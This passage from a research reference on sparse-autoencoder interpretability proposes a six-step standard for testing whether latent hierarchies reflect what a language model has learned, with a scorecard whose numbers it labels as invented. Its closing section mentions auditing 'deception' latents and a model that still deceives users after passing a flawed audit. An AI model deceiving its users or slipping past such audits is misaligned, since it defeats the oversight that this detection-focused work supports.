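The research group EleutherAI released SAEs for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and for a randomly initialised copy. Both sets were trained with the same recipe and data, at the same ten layers. *R* was between 1.004 and 1.007 for the random copy. It was higher at every layer of the trained model, and never below 1.010. Most of the uneven crowding was therefore absent in the untrained copy, so fitting an SAE doesn't produce it.

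The differences are small and come from a single pair of models. The measure also can't show that the latents are features, since a dictionary that lists the same perpendicular directions several times has a perfect ratio of 1. But testing a claimed hierarchy requires this kind of comparison, in which only the network's training differs between the two sides. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a nested dictionary.

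### Whether the same latents and links come back

If a hierarchy belongs to the network, retraining the dictionary from a different random start should find it again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure whether latents recur. Their score pairs every latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average similarity:

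$$\frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\,\sum_{(i,j)} \lvert a_i \cdot b_j \rvert$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the two dictionaries' decoder directions, scaled to length one. The score was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 30% of latents in standard SAEs recurred.

An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't show how many latents recurred. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.8, or most could be nearly identical and the rest unrelated. A tree is also harder to reproduce than a list of latents, because a link can recur only if both of its latents do. If 80% of latents recurred independently, both ends would recur for only 64% of links. If 30% did, both ends would recur for 9%. Even when both latents recur, the linking rule might not connect them again.

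An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its latents stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as strictly matched only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the 500-million-token SAE, with similarities above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, strict matches rose from 2% of latents at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final level.

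They also trained Matryoshka SAEs but report no matches for them. The Matryoshka scores also settled early. For one dictionary for the language model Qwen3-8B, the interpretability score was 0.848 with 5 million tokens and 0.850 with 500 million.

These comparisons may overstate how well latents recur when training starts from different random values. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same position number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the two runs started with the same random values.

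Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall within subspaces that do recur. Different runs may be choosing different axes for the same space. This is reassuring about reconstruction but not about a hierarchy, which depends on the choice of axes. "Rain" and "wind" span the same plane as the invented "bad weather" latent and its two children, but only the second set includes a parent.

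Grandien and colleagues concluded from their stable group counts that the structures aren't sensitive to training, but structures with the same number of groups can have different links. The hierarchical SAE had exactly 361 groups every time because its design fixes that number.

### A proposed standard

The six steps below are this reference's own proposal. Each one supports a different claim, and a tree can pass some and fail others.

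| Step | Procedure | What passing supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null controls | Repeat the whole analysis on artificial data without parents and on a random copy of the network | The method finds more links than it would without a learned hierarchy |
| 2. Retraining | Change the random start, level sizes and loss weights, and count the links that survive | The links don't depend on one training setup |
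| 3. Flat comparison | Apply the same linking rule to a flat dictionary | Nesting didn't create the links that both dictionaries share |
| 4. Guaranteed properties | Leave out every result that the design or linking rule ensures | The remaining results could have turned out differently |
| 5. Blind judgment | Ask people to judge real links mixed with planted false ones | People can recognise the links as parent and child |
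| 6. Intervention | Remove the parent and test children that played no part in finding it | Later layers use the general concept |

Null controls should include artificial data with independent features and artificial data with correlated features but no parents, as in the rain and wind example. The second kind is harder to make, and Korznikov and colleagues call it an open question how to add realistic correlations without arbitrary assumptions. A sensible response is to try several correlation patterns and report the highest rate of false links. The dictionaries trained on artificial data should have the same number of latents and the same amount of data as the real one, since both affect how many links a rule finds.

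Links from a random network need more careful interpretation, because some of them correctly describe the text. Subtracting the random network's links estimates how much of the tree depends on what the trained network learned.

A link survives retraining if the new dictionary contains a close match for both latents and the rule links them in the same direction. The match has to be strict because moderately similar latents can represent different concepts. One of Ghosh and colleagues' pairs had an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 but matched a latent for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

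Changing the loss weights can expose an invented parent that changing only the random start may miss. The invented "bad weather" parent has the lowest loss, so it could come back from every random start. Let β be the weight of the inner error and λ the penalty per active latent. The total loss is 0.1β + 0.5λ with the invented parent and 0.2β + 0.3λ with a separate latent for each combination of rain and wind. The invented parent beats this alternative only if β is greater than 2λ. In the Lily example, the real "female name" latent keeps firing on Lily whenever β is greater than λ. If λ is 0.2, lowering β from 1 to 0.3 should make training drop the invented parent and keep the real one.

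These limits depend on the frequencies and strengths in the two examples, so no single weight will separate real parents from invented ones in general. Some real parents will also disappear when β is low. But a parent that appears across a wide range of weights is less likely to be an artifact of one particular weight.

This step probably disadvantages rare concepts. Song and colleagues found that recurrence depends on how often a feature occurs, and a dictionary has fewer examples of a rare feature to learn from. Deception may be rare in ordinary text, so an auditor should compare its links with those of concepts of similar frequency before discarding them.

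**Flat comparison.** If a flat dictionary contains the same link as the nested one, the nested loss can't be its only cause. If the link appears only in the nested dictionary, nesting may have revealed a parent that absorption had hidden, or it may have created one. Only the other steps can help decide which.

Evidence for a hierarchy should exclude any property that the method guarantees. This rules out activation coverage in a gated tree and in any tree whose linking rule requires high coverage. Scores that the researchers used to choose a setting should also be excluded, unless they come from new data.

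Judges should rate the dictionary's parent-child links mixed with planted false ones, without being told which are which. Each planted link should join two latents that concern the same subject and fire about as often as those in the real pairs. Judges should see examples from each latent's full range of activation, and should rate each parent latent on its own as well as its links to its children.

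The **intervention** step applies the parent-swap test to a random sample of the surviving links. The sample should include links that people rejected in the previous step. If researchers test only the links that make sense to people, they can't discover a hierarchy that people wouldn't expect.

### A worked scorecard

Suppose a researcher finds 400 links in a nested dictionary, each with at least 90% coverage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

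| Check | Invented result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Links found | 400 | 400 |
| Null controls | 40 links in artificial data and 100 in a random network | About 300 above the higher null rate |
| Retraining | 240 of the 400 survive in at least four of five new dictionaries, as do 20 of the 100 null links | 240 links, or about 220 above the null rate |
| Flat comparison | 150 of the 240 also appear in a flat dictionary | 150 shared links and 90 that need nesting |
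| Guaranteed properties | The rule required 90% coverage | No links removed, but coverage no longer counts as evidence |
| Blind judgment | People accept 70 of 100 surviving links and 20 of 100 planted ones | About 171 readable links |
| Intervention | 18 of 60 surviving links pass, as do 3 of 60 planted ones | About 60 links that the network uses |

An untrained network would have produced about 100 links, compared with the 400 found here, but this null rate can't identify which of the 400 are false. In this example, 60% of all links survive, leaving 240, while only 20% of null links survive, leaving about 20. Subtracting these gives an excess of about 220 surviving links. Multiplying the original excess of 300 by the overall survival rate of 60% gives only 180, which is too low because null links survive less often than the others.

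People's approval needs a similar correction. Suppose they accept 90% of links already known to be good, such as pairs from WordNet, and 20% of false ones. If *s* is the share of surviving links that are readable, then

$$0.9\,s + 0.2\,(1 - s) = 0.7$$

so *s* is about 0.71, and 0.71 of 240 is about 171.

For the intervention, the difference between 30% and 5% is 25 percentage points, or about 60 of the 240 links. The samples are small, so the 95% range is wide, from about 29 to 91 links. If the test misses some parents that the network does use, the true number is higher.

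A paper that stopped after drawing the tree would report 400 links with excellent coverage. After all six steps, the researcher could report that 240 links are reproducible, that people can read most of them, and that the network probably uses about a quarter. An auditor would still need to know whether the "deception" links were among the 18 that passed, because a rate for the whole tree doesn't reliably predict the rate for one branch.

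### What published dictionaries have faced

The next table applies the standard to the published studies. "Built-in trees" means the H-SAE and the Tree SAE.

| Step | Nested dictionaries | Built-in trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null controls | Not faced. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on data without parents but drew no links | Not faced |
| 2. Retraining | Not faced for links. Studies report stable scores and counts | Not faced for links |
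| 3. Flat comparison | Mixed. Grandien and colleagues found fewer groups than in a flat SAE on two image encoders and more on a third | Mixed. Tree SAEs had more hierarchical links than flat SAEs on GPT-2, but the H-SAE's links on images made little sense |
| 4. Guaranteed properties | Passed for lower absorption, which nesting encourages but doesn't ensure | H-SAE failed on images. The Tree SAE kept its lead when Cao and colleagues ignored its built-in links |
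| 5. Blind judgment | Partly faced. Wittenmayer and colleagues' raters judged relatedness, with easy random pairs as the check | Not faced |
| 6. Intervention | Not faced | Not faced |

Most of the gaps are in the steps that bear directly on whether the network has the hierarchy. Nobody appears to have run the null controls or the intervention on nested dictionaries, so the dictionaries haven't failed those tests.

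Some gaps would take little work to fill. Anyone with the nested SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained at several loss weights could count the links that survive across those weights without further training, and Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data could provide a first null rate.

### The cost of the full standard

A group that can already run a study like Grandien and colleagues' could also do the training that the six steps require. The scorecard above needs six nested dictionaries for the real network, six for its random copy and one flat dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor to train each SAE. At that rate, all 13 dictionaries would take 156 hours, or six and a half days, on one processor. The artificial data would add little. Grandien and colleagues spent about 65 hours on training and 225 on computing their hierarchy scores,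 though on a different processor.

Retraining takes more compute for a suite such as Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five models. Its users could test a few layers and limit their claims to those. They shouldn't save compute by retraining on much less data, because latents trained on small samples recur less often. A link might then fail only because the new dictionary was trained on too little text.

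The steps also don't have to be done in order. Comparing with an existing flat dictionary and leaving out guaranteed properties take almost no effort. An auditor who cares about only one parent can go directly to the intervention and skip the rest of the tree. If removing the "deception" latent changes the model's behaviour on several unfamiliar kinds of deception, and removing matched control latents doesn't, the auditor has good evidence for that parent even if half the other links are false.

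### Trees that are useful anyway

Another fair objection is that a hierarchy can be useful without belonging to the network. Yang and colleagues matched theorems successfully without showing that Gemma uses any of the latents involved. A tree could help someone browse thousands of latents, as topic models help readers explore a collection of documents.

Weaker claims about a hierarchy need less evidence. A tree for browsing needs to be readable, and it helps if the links recur across training runs so that people don't have to relearn it. It doesn't need to pass an intervention test, but researchers should still measure its usefulness against a control. They could ask people to find particular latents using the tree, a plain searchable list, or a tree of the same shape with its links shuffled. If people did equally well with all three, the hierarchy wouldn't be helping them, however sensible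 it looked.

A hierarchy can also be useful for browsing without being reliable enough for auditing. Someone who finds "flattery" under "deception" in a browsing tool can check the examples and decide whether the grouping helps, so a misleading link wastes a few minutes. An auditor who suppresses the "deception" latent and expects flattery to stop is assuming that the network uses that parent. If the link is misleading, the auditor could approve a model that still deceives its users.
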